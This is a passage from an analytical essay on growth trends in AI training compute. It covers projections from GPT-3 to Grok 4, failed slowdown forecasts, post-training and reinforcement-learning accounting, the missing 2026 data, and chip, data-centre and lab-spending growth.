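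If we project from one system to a later one at the trend line's growth rate, the error is the ratio of how far each system sits above the line. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sit above it by about the same multiple, so a projection from GPT-3 lands close to GPT-4's actual compute. AlphaGo Zero used 1,700 times the compute the line gives for its date, while GPT-4 used 65 times, so a projection from AlphaGo Zero would overshoot GPT-4 26-fold even with the right growth rate.

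GPT-3 is therefore the better starting point, because it was about as exceptional for its time as the later models being predicted. Nobody could have known this in 2020, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by fitting a line to a group such as the ten largest models and projecting from that. The large-scale rate also loses its advantage over a longer period. Even starting from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, it gives 1 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a fifth of the estimate.

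### What became of the predicted slowdowns

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to show that it could not last. If it continued, the largest training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. The cost would pass that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and that of a year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion in today's terms, in October 2024. They expected the trend to break within two to three years if it hadn't already.

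Later systems cost far less to train than Lohn and Musser's trend line implied. The line had reached $450 million at the end of 2021 and would have reached roughly $2.5 trillion by the time Grok 4 appeared in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million, and that GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023. Lohn and Musser used a different method from Epoch AI to estimate costs, but that could not explain a gap of several thousandfold.

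The wider message that many readers would have taken from the paper was less accurate. Lohn and Musser wrote that deep learning would soon slow down because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors, though they allowed for further growth at a slower pace. Growth did settle at a lower rate than OpenAI's, but it had probably done so before they wrote, and the record for training compute rose more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

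Compute prices also fell faster than Lohn and Musser assumed. They expected the amount of compute a dollar buys to double every four years, or every two at best, but Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Their error doesn't undermine their conclusion, because by their own calculation, improvements of this size would have kept the cost of the 3.4-month trend below US GDP for only about a year longer.

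The cost argument now concerns larger sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction plans to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. However, the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

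Lohn made a more cautious forecast in December 2023, when he thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of most of the 2010s. He has been right so far. If the record for training compute had kept growing 6.9x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured among frontier models before GPT-3, it would have reached 6 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025, about 12 times Grok 4's total.

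Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models, but the later record contradicts this. Compute grew 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, only slightly slower than the 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One of his signs was that the wait between GPT models had roughly doubled each time. If it had doubled again, to about 2,000 days, and ended with the usual hundredfold increase, OpenAI's compute would have grown 2.3x a year. GPT-5 came after fewer than 900 days, but without the hundredfold increase.

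### GPT-5 and the difference between largest and best

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that followed the pattern of earlier GPT models would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its main stage of training. That would have been in line with the field, since growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 also gives about 10^27 FLOP by August 2025.

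OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Language models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and then post-training, which shapes how they respond. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods for "reasoning" models that made extra post-training far more useful. These methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data.

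In Epoch AI's illustration of the saving, which uses round figures, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training as before. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the experiments and training data would have taken too long to prepare while rivals, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding.

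If this account is right, GPT-5's training compute is weak evidence of what OpenAI could afford. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

The same article reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most 1.6x a year, whereas 5x a year would have multiplied compute by more than 50 over the same period. The largest models kept to the faster trend but were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used much more compute than GPT-4 without clearly beating its competitors. This affects every dataset built from important results, because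 such a dataset may leave out the largest models.

An analyst who repeated OpenAI's 2018 method in 2025 could have reported that growth had nearly stopped if they favored the best-known models, but would have reported growth of 4x or 5x a year if they ranked models by compute.

### What now belongs to a training run

Post-training has also made training compute harder to define. Much of the new work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Part of the run therefore consists of using the model to generate its own training data.

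A Transformer uses about two FLOP per parameter to produce a token and about six to learn from one. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length to each problem and learns from only one. For each token in that one answer, the run uses 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter. The standard formula, applied to the tokens the model learned from, would give 6, while an estimate from chips and running time would normally include all 26. The two methods, which agreed closely for AlexNet, could then differ more than fourfold for the same run.

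AlphaGo Zero's simulated games raised the same problem in 2017. Analysts could set that program aside as an unusual case, but this is much harder to do with a method that leading language models now share.

When post-training took 1% of total compute, counting it or leaving it out made no difference to a trend, but its share has risen quickly. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months. Leaving it out would then halve the total, an error equal to about half a year of growth at 4x a year. The tenfold pace could not continue for long after that, because each further increase would multiply nearly all of the compute used to train the model. DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's data from March 2026 has a separate column for post-training compute, so an analyst can see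 which part of training an estimate covers where that column has an entry.

Synthetic data also makes it less clear which compute counts toward a model's training total. A developer can train a large model, use it to generate text, and train a smaller model on that text. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Including it would give some small models very large totals, and would count the large model's compute again for every model trained on its text. Leaving it out lets a developer reduce a model's official total by moving work to an earlier project.

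### The missing figures for 2026

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026. But the prediction remains unconfirmed because the leading developers no longer publish the necessary details. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, from July 2025.

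At 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run should have reached 3 or 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Taken at face value, the record shows no growth over those 16 months, but this may be due entirely to missing data. The flat record after AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, came from systems with published details. Treating Grok 4 as the true record holder in November 2026 would lower growth since GPT-4 from 4.0x to 2.4x a year, almost exactly the large-scale rate that fit so poorly up to 2025.

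Epoch AI hasn't announced a new break. Its November 2026 dashboard shows that training compute among the top five language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. At Epoch AI's reported rate of 5x a year, that growth would take 5.7 years. If the count starts in early 2020, the fit extends only to about the end of 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about 2026 models.

One indirect sign suggests that growth in training compute has not sped up. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This evidence is second-hand and concerns only one company.

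### Chips, data centres and budgets

Without figures for single runs, analysts can still measure the resources that make such runs possible.

| Measure | Growth per year | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x since 2024; about 6x in 2023 | Every buyer and every use |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x since August 2024 (doubling every 7 months) | Other projects and other tenants |
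| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | Experiments and serving customers |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | Experiments and serving customers |

All four rates are below the 5x a year for frontier language models, but training compute can grow faster than capacity if runs also get longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplied by the 3.3x for the largest site, this gives 4.6x a year, within the interval of 4x to 6x for training compute. Once training time stops growing, single-site capacity would support growth of only 3.3x a year.

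The data-centre figures also show whether a run on the old trend was physically possible. They measure capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, had the capacity of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. Three months at a third of peak speed would come to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. Its successor, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. Three months at the same fraction of peak speed would come to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is what the 4-5x trend requires.

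So the trend could have continued, but the capacity figures can't show that anyone used a whole site for a single training run. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. A developer may also spread a run over several sites, in which case the capacity of the largest site doesn't limit the size of the run.

Growth in site capacity has varied as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in April 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's later figure for data centres is seven months, but it uses a slightly different measure, so the apparent speed-up may not be real. The sites now planned suggest slower growth, though larger projects may yet be announced for the same period. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January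 2028, which implies growth of only about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2.

Chip sales are less directly tied to single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20-30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and much of that went to experiments and customers. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, but this had no obvious effect on the largest runs, which grew 4x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. A small dip in sales would not mean much either. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

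Even the total compute of one laboratory is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips among its own researchers, its cloud customers and its other products.

Spending figures are more precise but combine more activities. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI has separated research compute from other compute for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The research figures exclude the cost of serving customers but still include experiments. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

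These measures are most useful for showing how long the 4-5x rate can last. Leading laboratories have grown their compute faster than the world's chip supply because they started with a small share of it. If their compute grew 5x a year while the total grew 2.5x, their share would double every year, rising from 20-30% in 2025 to the whole supply in about two years. Epoch AI expects the growth of the top laboratories to depend more directly on total chip production well before that point. Keeping up the pace would then require chip production to accelerate, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.
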